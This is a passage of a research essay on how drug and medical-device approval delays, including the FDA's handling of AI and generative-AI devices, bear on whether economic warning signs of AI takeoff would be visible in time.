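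Submission to the British safety review was voluntary until 1971, but Wardell and Lasagna report that nearly every company complied. Comparing Britain with the United States therefore measures the effect of America's stricter approval rules, but it can't show what would happen with no prior approval.

Grabowski and colleagues measured cost, but their appendix also has estimates of time. The period from first research spending to sale grew from 2.5 years in the mid-1950s to 8 years in the early 1970s. The FDA's review accounts for 20 of those 66 extra months. The other 46 came from longer development, which includes tests the law required and tests companies would have run anyway to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

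### How long patients waited

Wardell and Lasagna compared when individual drugs went on sale in Britain and the United States. They counted 180 new drugs in nine areas of medicine between 1962 and 1971.

| Where the drug was on sale by the end of 1971 | Drugs | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries, Britain first | 43 | 2.8 years |
| Both countries, United States first | 25 | 2.4 years |
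| Both countries, same year | 14 | None |
| Britain only | 77 | – |
| United States only | 21 | – |

The 2.8-year figure covers only the drugs that Britain got first, so it overstates the average American lag. Britain had a total of 120 years of earlier access to the shared drugs, and the United States had 59. Averaged over all 82 shared drugs, the difference is a net American lag of about nine months per drug.

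Most of the British advantage was in drugs that the United States did not have, but some of these arrived later. Cromolyn sodium, which helps prevent asthma attacks, counted as a British-only drug in 1971. It reached American patients in 1973, five and a half years after British ones, and 55 other countries had it before the United States did. The nine-month figure is too low because it leaves out such cases.

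A drug could also be on sale without approval for its most valuable use. American doctors had the heart drug propranolol for years before the FDA approved it for angina in 1973. They could legally prescribe it for unapproved uses, but doing so would not have helped them in a malpractice suit.

Wardell and Lasagna tried to count the deaths that slower American approval had caused and prevented. The United States had no benzodiazepine sleeping pill, a relatively safe type, for five years after Britain approved one. They estimated that at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning by sedatives and sleeping pills in that time, and that promptly introducing and promoting a safer pill could have prevented a third of those deaths. They based that fraction on one such drug's share of prescriptions in New Zealand, so the estimate assumes that the people most at risk would have switched as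 readily as everyone else. They also found that few drugs sold only in Britain had later proved too toxic, and that these had done little harm in total. They concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution.

Their own examples show how hard it is to judge the benefit of getting a drug early. They called Britain's four-year lead with clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, a distinct medical advantage if the drug prevented vascular disease. A large American trial later failed to support its use in patients who had already had a heart attack.

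The American lag continued after Britain tightened its law. *The drug lag* (Kaitin et al., 1989) counted 114 drugs introduced first in Britain and 41 introduced first in the United States from 1977 to 1987. The lag was about 1.9 years in both the last five years of the period and the five before. Both countries now required proof of effectiveness, so that requirement alone can't explain the difference. How each agency applied its rules and where companies chose to launch must have mattered too. The gap in availability had narrowed, however, with 70 drugs available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States.

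The wait also varied greatly by type of drug. Britain led by 5.1 years in respiratory drugs and 3.2 years in heart drugs, but by only 0.8 years in drugs against infection. Grabowski and colleagues had suggested that this was partly because it is much easier to prove that an antibiotic works than that a heart drug does.

### Important drugs moved faster

The largest figure in this literature comes from *Do Important Drugs Reach the Market Sooner?* (Dranove and Meltzer, 1994), which found that the average time from a drug's first patent application anywhere in the world to its FDA approval rose from 3.5 to 13.5 years after 1962. Most of the ten extra years can't be official review, which had grown by less than two years by the early 1970s. The interval also includes laboratory work, trials, and any time a company left a compound undeveloped, so it is much longer than the delay that approval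 caused.

Dranove and Meltzer examined whether drugs differed in ways the average didn't show. They developed measures of a drug's importance and found that companies and the FDA moved more important drugs through development and approval faster. They concluded that earlier work had probably overstated the harm from approval lags.

The average approval delay can overstate how long the benefits of new drugs are delayed. For example, if approval delays nine minor drugs by four years each and one major drug by one year, the average delay is 3.7 years. But if the major drug provides 70% of the total benefit, the delay weighted by benefit is only 1.9 years. The same applies to an economic warning sign, since the products with the largest effects contribute most to it.

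This finding compares important drugs with unimportant ones, so it does not show that the important ones arrived promptly. Rifampin, one of the least toxic of the highly effective tuberculosis drugs, reached 50 other countries before the United States.

### The lag reverses

By the 1990s the pattern had changed. *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* (Olson, 2013) cites counts showing that first launches in the United States rose from 44 in 1982–92 to 156 in 1993–2003, while those in the European Union fell from 260 to 151. Part of the change came after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster review.

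Nicholas Downing of the Yale School of Medicine led a comparison of the American, European and Canadian regulators for drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. The United States was first to approve 64% of the drugs also approved in Europe and 86% of those also approved in Canada, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals.

*Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* (Lythgoe and colleagues, 2022) found that between 2010 and 2019 the median time from application to approval for cancer drugs was 200 days in the United States and 426 in the European Union. The European figure includes a two-month wait for the European Commission to confirm its experts' recommendation. For rare-disease drugs that the FDA approved between mid-2020 and mid-2023, *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated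 drugs* reports medians of 244 days for the FDA and 353 for the European Medicines Agency (EMA), excluding the Commission's step.

Faster review is only part of the explanation, because companies choose where to apply first. In the cancer study, they applied first to the FDA for 72% of the drugs, usually only weeks earlier. But for 12 of the 89 drugs, the FDA had granted approval before the company applied in Europe, so European regulators could not have caused the wait between that approval and the European application.

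Companies have a reason to launch new drugs first in the United States, where they can generally set their own prices. Many other governments first assess how much a new drug improves on existing treatments, then use the result to negotiate its price or limit coverage. Researchers at the Brown University School of Public Health (2026) found that Americans get more new drugs and get them sooner, but that many of the extra drugs offer patients no meaningful gain. Companies seem to submit these lower-value drugs earlier in the United States than elsewhere. The modern American lead therefore consists partly of drugs that add little benefit, and the same could have been true of some of Britain's lead in the 1960s.

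A newer study, Lau and Seifert's *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (2025), found a much smaller difference in timing for approvals from 2013 to 2023. For drugs that both agencies approved, Europe was later by an average of just over one month. The study used only the calendar year of each approval, and a few extreme cases, from 11 years earlier in Europe to 9 years later, affect the average. Europe approved most of the middle half of the drugs in the same calendar year as the United States or the next.

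A drug can go on sale well after it is approved. Mulcahy found in *Comparing New Prescription Drug Availability and Launch Timing in the United States* that the fastest countries after the United States were Japan, where drugs launched about nine months later on average, and Germany, about a year later. Some of that time is spent on pricing and other commercial decisions, and counts as adoption lag.

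### Drugs that never arrive and drugs kept out

Studies of Asian countries often measure missing drugs separately from late ones. *Bridging the new drug access gap between China and the United States* uses "absolute drug lag" for whether a drug arrives at all and "relative drug lag" for how long patients wait. It cites a median delay in China of 3.7 years relative to the United States or the European Union.

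A study that looks only at waiting times can report progress while patients are missing more treatments. *Transition from drug lag to drug loss in pediatric oncology* reports that the median wait for children's cancer drugs in Japan after American approval fell from 48.9 months for drugs approved before 2017 to 21.1 months for later ones. Those medians cover only the drugs that Japan eventually approved, and a substantial share of the newer drugs had not arrived at all. Part of the apparent improvement also arises because recently approved drugs have not had time to accumulate long delays.

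A drug's absence from a market is also hard to attribute to the regulator. Lau and Seifert counted 185 drugs that only the FDA had approved and 42 that only the EMA had. Some of the 185 may have had approval from individual European countries, which the count left out. Also, 43 of the 185 dated from 2023, so European review may not have been finished. In other cases the company never applied.

Outright rejections are the clearest evidence of drugs kept out, but the FDA and the EMA can interpret the same evidence differently. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced deposits of a protein in the brain, although the maker had stopped both main trials early when the drug seemed unlikely to work. The EMA refused it because of the risk of brain swelling and bleeding and the weak evidence that it helped patients. The reverse happened with the anaemia drug roxadustat,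 which the EMA approved and the FDA rejected over the risk of blood clots. The EMA also refused lecanemab, another Alzheimer's drug, but reconsidered and approved it in November 2024. The initial rejection therefore became a delay, with European patients getting the drug more than a year after the FDA approved it in 2023.

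## What happened when drug and device approval got faster

Countries differ in so many ways that comparing them rarely isolates the effect of approval rules. A change in one country's rules is usually a better test, because most other things stay much the same from one year to the next. The best-studied change is the system of fees that American drug companies have paid the FDA since 1992. The fee for each application containing clinical data started at $100,000 and had reached $573,500 by 2004. In return, the FDA had to respond to 90% of applications on time, which meant within six months for priority drugs and twelve (later ten) for the rest.

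### How much time the fees saved

Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues used data on 662 approvals from 1979 onward in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (2004). The time from application to approval fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. It had already been falling by 1.7% a year, and that trend alone would have brought it down to 20.4 months. Berndt and colleagues attribute the other 6.2 months of the reduction, nearly two-thirds of the total, to the fee laws.

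The laws covered the whole industry, so the only comparison is with the trend before they passed. Patient groups were also demanding faster approval of AIDS drugs in those years. The study adjusts for the type of drug and its priority, but it can't separate the effect of the fees from that of a general change in attitude at the agency.

The FDA could also meet a deadline by sending the company a list of deficiencies instead of an approval. It generally responded on time in the first five years, but only 14% of standard drugs were approved within twelve months.

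*Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, 2019) reports that the economist Tomas Philipson and others valued the time saved by faster approval at $14–31 billion, shared between patients and companies. They estimated that even the worst-case harm from unsafe drugs was much smaller. Mary Olson objects in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* that the estimate of the patients' share is probably too high, because it relies on drug sales and insured patients buy drugs that they would not consider worth the full price.

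The fees shortened only the official review. Chorniy and colleagues estimate that human trials take about ten years, so cutting six months from the review shortened the path from first human trial to approval by less than 5%.

### Generic drugs and Covid vaccines

Congress tried the same bargain in 2012 for generic drugs, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. This time the median wait for approval rose from 32 months in 2012 to 42 in 2015. Approvals increased only in 2017, when a new FDA commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, made competition a priority and Congress told the agency to prioritize drugs with few manufacturers. Mulligan compares Gottlieb's two years as commissioner with the two years before and the two after.

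| | May 2015 – April 2017 | May 2017 – April 2019 | May 2019 – April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic approvals per month | 54 | 73 | 61 |
| Change in prescription drug prices relative to general inflation | +3.7% | −1.5% | −5.1% |

The prices are weaker evidence than the approvals. They fell most in the last period, after approvals had slowed again. This could be a delayed effect of the earlier approvals, or it could have another cause. One possible cause is Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Medicaid pays for drugs according to their average commercial price, so companies have more reason to raise that price when it covers more people. Enrolment rose and fell with prices in the first two periods, but in the third it rose while prices fell.

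Delaying approval of a generic produces little new knowledge, because doctors already know that the drug works. But the delay can keep prices high and keep an economic effect out of the statistics. The FDA found that a generic cost 6% less than the branded drug when one manufacturer had approval, 48% less with two, and 56% less with three. While the second application waits for approval, most of the price drop doesn't happen, even though the drug has existed for years.

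Mulligan also estimated what a six-month delay to Covid vaccines would cost the United States. The simpler method counts only deaths. It assumes that 250,000 people would die of Covid in six months without a vaccine, that a vaccine would prevent 90% of those deaths, and that each death prevented is worth $2.1 million, a figure that reflects the age and poor health of many victims. The estimated cost is $0.47 trillion.

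The second method also counts what people give up to avoid infection, such as work and schooling. The six months cost $0.68 trillion if the vaccine raises private production by 3% and cuts deaths by a third, and $2.05 trillion if it raises production by 10% and cuts deaths by two-thirds.

These calculations assume that approval six months earlier would have brought every later step forward by six months. That is doubtful for 2020, because companies had distributed only about 14 million doses by the end of December, in a country of some 330 million people, and doctors would have had very few to give in June. Even so, the example shows that a single product awaiting approval can, in rare cases, be important enough to change national output by several per cent.

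### Was the waiting time useful?

The extra wait for approval was mostly wasted if drugs approved faster are just as safe, but partly useful if they are more dangerous.

Olson studied drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004, when the United States largely stopped getting new drugs later than Europe. Drugs that had been on sale abroad for longer before American approval had fewer harmful reactions reported in their first two years on the American market. Foreign patients had in effect tested these drugs, and the United States lost that information when it began approving drugs sooner.

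But drugs launched first in the United States had fewer serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad. Olson suggests that companies may have brought their strongest applications to the FDA first. The result was about the same for novel drugs as for the others, which makes it less likely that companies were simply launching unoriginal, low-risk drugs there. All these counts depend on doctors and patients choosing to report reactions. They also depend on how many people take each drug, which Olson could adjust for only roughly.

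Other research on the fee laws is divided. Chorniy and colleagues list three studies that found no link between faster review and later drug withdrawals, but withdrawals are rare. Olson's earlier papers found more adverse reactions after faster reviews, while Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang found no relationship.

The deadlines may also have caused problems. In 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA disputed his data, and he published corrected figures. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later left the market or received the FDA's most severe warning, compared with 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs compared with 11, so a handful of corrections could change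 the gap considerably. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings in the first version and said the FDA had missed many too.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeated the analysis with data from a longer period. Approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and the drugs approved then again had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggest that the agency cut short the last stage of its deliberations, when it decides on the warnings and the plan for managing risks.

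In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reply that this analysis contains clear errors and omits obvious confounding variables. For example, a drug with a troubling safety record might take longer to review and so be more likely to reach the deadline, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody rushed. If Carpenter and colleagues are right, the harm still came from rushing the final weeks rather than from fast review itself, since a drug approved in its third month was under no pressure from a six-month deadline.

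### Products that companies never develop

A delay reduces the profit from a product, so companies may start fewer projects. Chorniy and colleagues describe a study of seven large American drug companies during the 1990s, in which John Vernon and others estimated that a 10% cut in approval time raised research spending by 0.9 to 1.7%. The fee laws cut approval time by about 30% compared with the old trend, which would imply 3 to 5% more research spending. The estimate relies on only nine yearly observations, in a decade when much else changed for drug companies.

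To get more data, Chorniy and colleagues compared diseases instead of years. They took the review times of 171 drugs approved between 1999 and 2005 and counted the drugs in development for each disease in 2006. Their basic result is

N = constant − 6.39 × ln(T) + an adjustment for the burden of the disease

where N is the number of drugs in development for a disease and T is the average time the FDA had taken to review recent drugs for it or for closely related conditions. The average review took 466 days. Starting from there, an extra 78 days goes with one fewer drug in development, compared with an average of 9.6 per disease. Doubling the review time goes with about four fewer (6.39 × ln 2 = 4.4), not the six that the paper gives.

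This is a correlation, because nobody changed the review times to see what companies would do. A disease that scientists understand poorly may have both slow reviews and few candidate drugs. The study uses the page count of the FDA's review documents as a rough proxy for complexity, but page count had no significant relationship with the number of drugs. Many of the averages also come from one or two approvals.

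Some of the variation in review times seems to come from the FDA itself. Another study cited in the paper found that the agency's neurology division took nearly 600 days per drug and its cancer division under 200, and attributed the gap largely to efficiency. But cancers were also among the diseases with the most drugs in development, with 106 for breast cancer alone. The correlation may partly reflect how much money and science go into cancer, which would attract companies however fast the FDA worked.

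Economists disagree widely about how strongly companies respond to profit. Mulligan assumes that a 1% increase in an innovator's reward yields less than 0.1% more new drugs, a figure that follows from assuming patents have the ideal length. He contrasts this with a well-known estimate that a 1% larger market yields 4 to 6% more new drugs. Depending on which figure is closer to the truth, the effect of delay in deterring new drugs could be negligible or larger than the direct effect of the delay.

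### Medical devices

Devices are more like software than drugs are, because manufacturers improve them in small steps and the FDA regulates medical AI as a device. American law sorts types of device into three classes. Makers of Class I devices, such as simple tubing, mostly need only to register their factories. For a Class II device, the FDA usually has to clear it as substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Class III devices carry the highest risk and generally need full approval based on clinical evidence.

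Stern (2014), in *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the first high-risk device in each new category with the next one to enter, using data from 1977 to 2007. In the 2017 version of the paper, the first devices spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in the approval process. Stern estimates that a delay this long adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market.

Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* attributes the delays to uncertainty about the regulation itself. For instance, some defibrillators took longer to approve when the FDA put them in a new product category, even though the agency already knew the technology.

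Drugs show the opposite pattern. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, found that the first drugs for a disease tended to win approval faster. Organised patients press hardest for approval when they have no treatment. A new kind of device may have no organised group pressing for it. If medical AI follows the device pattern, approval will most delay the first product of each kind, which would be the most informative early sign of a gradual takeoff.

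The best evidence on how companies decided whether to develop devices at all comes from *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025). The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device to a less strictly regulated class. Rogers compared these types with similar ones that stayed in their class and with ones that moved later.

| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Patents and FDA submissions up 140–315% | Modest rise in patents |
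| Firms new to devices | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Serious adverse events | No significant change | Significant fall |

Soft contact lenses were among the types that moved from Class III to Class II, and a later patent in the field was worth an estimated $930 million. The FDA reclassified the lenses in 1994, nearly a decade after deciding to do so. Such long and unpredictable waits help the study because they make it unlikely that the FDA acted just as an invention was about to appear. For the moves to Class II, Rogers also left out types that the FDA reclassified at a company's request. Patents for those types jumped in the year of the announcement, perhaps because companies request reclassification when they have something ready.

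Rogers attributes the fall in harm after deregulation mainly to greater exposure to lawsuits. Companies could use FDA clearance as a defence in court, but lost that defence when their devices moved to Class I. Safety improved mostly at large firms, which have the most to lose in court, while small firms can escape big claims through bankruptcy. When the FDA deregulated more device types after the defence had already disappeared, safety did not change.

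These results apply only to established devices. The FDA chose device types with a long record of use, and Rogers warns that relaxing the rules early, while engineers are still discovering how a device can fail, may increase both innovation and risk. So the results are reasonably good evidence that approval holds back later improvements, but they do little to show that new medical AI could safely skip it.

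The increase in innovation is also far larger than Vernon's estimate for drugs. The two studies measure different things (patents in a narrow field and the total spending of large firms), but the rule changes also differed. The drug fees shortened only the review, whereas moving devices out of Class III also removed most of the required clinical testing. In an industry survey of 204 mostly young firms, the average cost of approval was $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II. This suggests that required testing discourages companies more than the wait for review does.

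Europe has recently moved towards stricter medical device rules. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that the resulting delays reduce innovation relied mostly on companies' own statements until two studies appeared in 2026. One is an economic model in which delay discourages development because a patent's term keeps running while the company waits for approval. In the model, giving the highest-risk devices three more years of protection would raise development effort for the European market by about 13%. The 13% figure depends on the model's assumptions, but each month of delay does shorten the patent protection left after approval.

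Approval rules also deter companies from developing some products, so they hide more economic warning signs than the waiting times alone would. But deterrence may also move those signs elsewhere. A software company that gives up on a medical product can assign the same engineers to a product that needs no permit, and its success there would be visible.

### Approval as a source of information

Required tests also create public knowledge. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied this with coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold heart arteries open. Between 2004 and 2013, Europe required evidence that a stent was safe, while the United States also required evidence that it was effective. European doctors could choose among 39 stents on average, and American doctors among 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier.

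Of the stents sold in Europe, 81% never reached the United States, but these made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors implanted, so their absence mattered less than their number suggests. Only 20% of the Europe-only stents had a published clinical trial, compared with 85% of the FDA-approved stents, and the trials of the FDA-approved stents had 4.7 times as many patients.

Grennan and Town tested whether doctors valued the extra evidence by looking at how European hospitals used stents that were still in American trials. Use of these stents increased and became steadier over time, as expected if doctors were learning that the stents worked. Neither happened with stents that were not in American trials. Doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use, because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and how they fared.

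The companies chose which stents to test in America, and those stents were better on average from the start. Grennan and Town argue that doctors were at first equally uncertain about these stents and the others, so the later difference in uncertainty came from the trials. They also assume that trials of the other stents would have been just as informative. On that basis, they estimate that the American rules were close to ideal and that Europe would have gained from at least six more months of testing.

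This complicates the claim that approval hides warning signs. American rules delayed these stents for American patients, but meanwhile European doctors learned how good the stents were from the trials those rules required. A required trial of an AI product could likewise reveal a striking ability before the product earned any money. Without the requirement, the company might sell sooner but publish less, and outsiders would have to infer the ability from sales.

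The information is not always public when it would be most useful. As Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues point out, American law barred the FDA from even acknowledging a pending drug application until it approved the drug. Companies may announce good results, but they have less reason to publish disappointing ones, and if they abandon a product before testing it, there are no results to publish. Trials also measure how well a product does its intended job, so a trial of an AI that reads scans could miss a more general ability in the same system.

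## Medical AI: time from working system to routine use

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, so AI built for those purposes usually needs the FDA's permission before it goes on sale. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the agency's public list of AI-enabled devices, the latest from June 2026. The FDA authorised 18 in 2016 and 335 in 2025, an average increase of more than a third per year.

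The total overstates the number of distinct products because new versions of a device can have their own entries. The 1,614 authorisations cover about 1,195 devices. Aidoc, which makes software that flags urgent scans, has 35 entries under six product names. About a quarter of the list is ultrasound machines, scanners and other imaging equipment, in which AI typically reduces noise or helps position the patient rather than making a diagnosis.

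Counts for recent years, however, are too low because the FDA adds some devices to its list late. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found 168 authorisations for 2024 when they consulted the list in May 2025. By October 2026, the list had 235 for 2024.

### Clearance by likeness to an older product

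Nearly all these devices reached the market through 510(k), the route for devices substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Devices of low or moderate risk with nothing similar on the market go through De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. The review times below come from Almarie and colleagues for 2024, and from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* for 952 devices authorised between 1995 and 2024.

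| Route | Authorisations to June 2026 | Median review, 1995–2024 | Median review, 2024 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 | 134 days | 151 days |
| De Novo | 40 | 264 days | 372 days |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 349 days | None that year |

The 510(k) route dominates partly because each De Novo grant creates a category that later products can use. In 2018 the FDA granted one to software that alerts stroke teams when a scan suggests a blocked artery in the brain. By June 2026 the agency had cleared 85 more products in that category, from 27 manufacturers. A company using the 510(k) route compares its product with an older one, which need not use AI. Of the 141 older products that companies cited as their main comparison in 2024, Almarie and colleagues could identify only 91 as AI devices.

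Radiology accounts for 76% of all authorisations. It also has the largest number of older AI products for new applications to cite, going back to a 1998 system for reading mammograms. Only 1.5% of radiology devices used one of the two slower routes, compared with 11% in other specialties.

In 2024 the typical De Novo device waited about seven months longer than the typical 510(k) device. Only nine AI devices took the De Novo route that year, but the gap is close to the 7.2 months that Stern found for the first high-risk device of each kind. The delay again falls mostly on the first product in a category, and later ones wait about five months.

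Required testing adds to these review times, but few makers of AI devices seem to have run anything like a drug trial. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public summaries for 691 devices and found six that reported a randomised trial. Of the summaries that described how the company collected its data, 83% reported using only existing records. A company can test software on stored scans much faster than it can recruit patients and follow them for years. The summaries leave out a great deal, so some companies may have done more testing than they reported, but required testing probably takes far less time for these devices than for drugs.

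Later improvements may need permission too. Christiano raised this problem for self-driving cars, and the FDA has partly addressed it for medical software. A company can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the updates it expects to make and explains how it will check them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those updates without a new application. Only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had one. The FDA finalised its guidance on the plans that year, so the share may have risen since.

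### Splitting the three-to-five-year estimate

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by some thirty governments, puts the extra time medical AI needs for approval, clinical integration and training at three to five years. This range combines approval delay with adoption lag, and the review times let readers roughly separate the two.

A 151-day 510(k) review is 14% of a three-year total and 8% of a five-year one. For a 372-day De Novo review, the shares are 34% and 20%. Required testing would increase these shares. If a 510(k) company also spent a full year on tests it would otherwise have skipped, which is probably a generous assumption, approval would account for 28% to 47% of the total, and adoption would still take up more than half.

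Approval delays therefore make a warning come too late in only a narrow range of cases. If dangerous AI arrives four years after useful AI, as Davidson's estimates suggest, a five-month review makes the warning late only when approval and adoption together take between 4 and 4.4 years. For a De Novo device with a one-year review, the range is 4 to 5 years.

Insurance claims are direct evidence of slow adoption, because the devices they cover were already authorised. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Kevin Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for billing codes created for medical AI. The FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices by then, but only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic retinopathy (a form of eye damage), had more than 10,000 claims. Use was much more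 common in richer and more urban areas and near university hospitals.

Claims data miss any software that a hospital buys from its own budget and does not bill for separately, which probably includes many radiology tools. The figures are also more than three years old. They still show that hundreds of products could be legal to sell while insurers paid for very few of them.

Radiology shows the same gap between permission and economic effect. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The FDA has since issued about 1,200 authorisations for radiology devices. Yet Deena Mousa reported in *The algorithm will see you now* (2025) that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. One reason is that most of the tools look for only one or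 a few conditions, while radiologists read every kind of scan, talk to patients and other doctors, and take legal responsibility for the result.

Approval rules may partly explain that narrowness. A company gets the quickest review by building something that resembles an existing product, and existing products mostly do one task each. A system that could read any chest X-ray and write the whole report would be more useful to a hospital, but it has no obvious older counterpart. The approval system may therefore indirectly cause some of the apparent slow adoption of cleared devices, and the calculation above would not count that effect.

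### Generative AI

Systems that write whole reports use generative AI, the type behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which has been available to the public since November 2022. The FDA had authorised none of these systems by late summer or autumn 2026, when a government spokesperson answered MedTech Dive's questions about the agency's plans, although it had authorised more than 1,500 other AI devices.

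Many companies had avoided asking the FDA for a decision, so finished products had not necessarily been waiting almost four years for one. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises on device regulation, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Their makers concentrate on administrative work until the agency explains what evidence it wants, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature that gives users wellness advice, and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA.

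These choices are an example of the deterrence that Rogers and others found for older devices. They also show how deterrence moves the economic signs of a takeoff to other kinds of work. If AI saves a hospital money on paperwork, that saving is visible even while the same model is not legally allowed to diagnose anyone.

A few companies have chosen the regulated route. The FDA has given "breakthrough" status to tools from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. This status gives the companies closer contact with reviewers but not permission to sell the tools.

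On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it should regulate such devices. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the FDA paper's 26 questions and main proposals. The agency would judge a device's risk on two scales, one for how independently it acts, from giving general information to treating patients without supervision, and one for how much harm a wrong answer could do.

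A generative AI device has too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all, so the FDA suggests assessing it somewhat as medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. The device would first undergo standard tests of clinical knowledge and safety. The company would then check its performance in practice, for example by running it on real cases without anyone acting on its answers.

The pass mark could matter as much as the method. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the FDA is considering two benchmarks for devices, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and the median clinician in practice. A system better than most doctors but worse than a panel would meet only the second.

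The agency is also considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after sale, which would directly shorten the approval delay. Lenz, who advises device companies, points out that earlier FDA guidance allowed this exchange in some cases but that the agency has been reluctant to make it. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that it is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

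Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, hospitals and companies sent hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, warned that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. It wanted the FDA to test devices on specific clinical tasks rather than general "competency". It also feared that sharp boundaries between risk categories would lead companies to design products around them.

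Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. A hospital that expects to be blamed for the failures of a system it cannot inspect has good reason to delay using it, even after the FDA has cleared it. Settling who is responsible could therefore speed up adoption as well as approval.

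New guidance on AI is among the FDA's priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Companies that wait for the guidance before applying could lose most of another year.

### A pilot that lets devices skip the wait

In December 2025 the FDA announced a pilot, called TEMPO, through which some devices can reach patients before the agency authorises them. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* page, the agency may choose not to enforce the authorisation requirement while a company takes part. The company must collect data on how patients fare, and the FDA expects it to use those data later in a normal application.

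The exemption is narrow. It applies only to care under ACCESS, a new payment scheme within Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The device must treat one of a set of common conditions, such as diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain or depression, and must not pose a serious risk. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten American manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, or about forty at most. By comparison, it authorised 335 AI devices by the ordinary routes in 2025.

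Joining the pilot has also been slow. The FDA began accepting expressions of interest on 2 January 2026 and named the first participant, Dexcom, on 22 July, 201 days later. The median 510(k) device in 2024 took 151 days to get full clearance. The comparison is a little unfair to a new programme, and later participants have joined faster, bringing the total to four by 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*.

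One of the four, Limbic, offers an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, to Medicare patients with depression or anxiety. So a generative system can reach patients in a regulated medical role even though the FDA has never authorised one. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) notice warns that the agency has not yet evaluated whether devices in the pilot work.

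TEMPO also reduces one cause of adoption lag, because ACCESS makes recurring payments for managing a patient's condition. Companies with a cleared device usually have to persuade insurers to pay for it separately. If devices in the pilot spread much faster than cleared devices outside it, payment may explain more of the difference than approval does, since cleared devices can already be sold.

### State licensing

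The FDA decides which medical devices companies may sell, but the states decide who may practise medicine. Their laws reserve prescribing and psychotherapy for licensed people. An AI system cannot hold a licence, so its maker cannot apply for one. The state has to waive or change its law before the system can prescribe or provide psychotherapy.

In January 2026, Utah began a small trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The system does not start new treatments. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the trial leaves out painkillers and some other riskier medicines.

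Illinois, by contrast, enacted a law in August 2025 that forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work. The FDA's pilot waives only federal requirements, so a voice agent like Limbic's could be accepted into the federal programme and still violate Illinois law.

The delay for an AI therapist in Illinois has no set end. But differences between states make the effect of the rules easier to see, as follows from Christiano's argument about permissive jurisdictions. If Utah's trial goes well and the state extends it, researchers can compare waiting times, costs and errors there with those in states that still require a doctor.

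### Advice without approval

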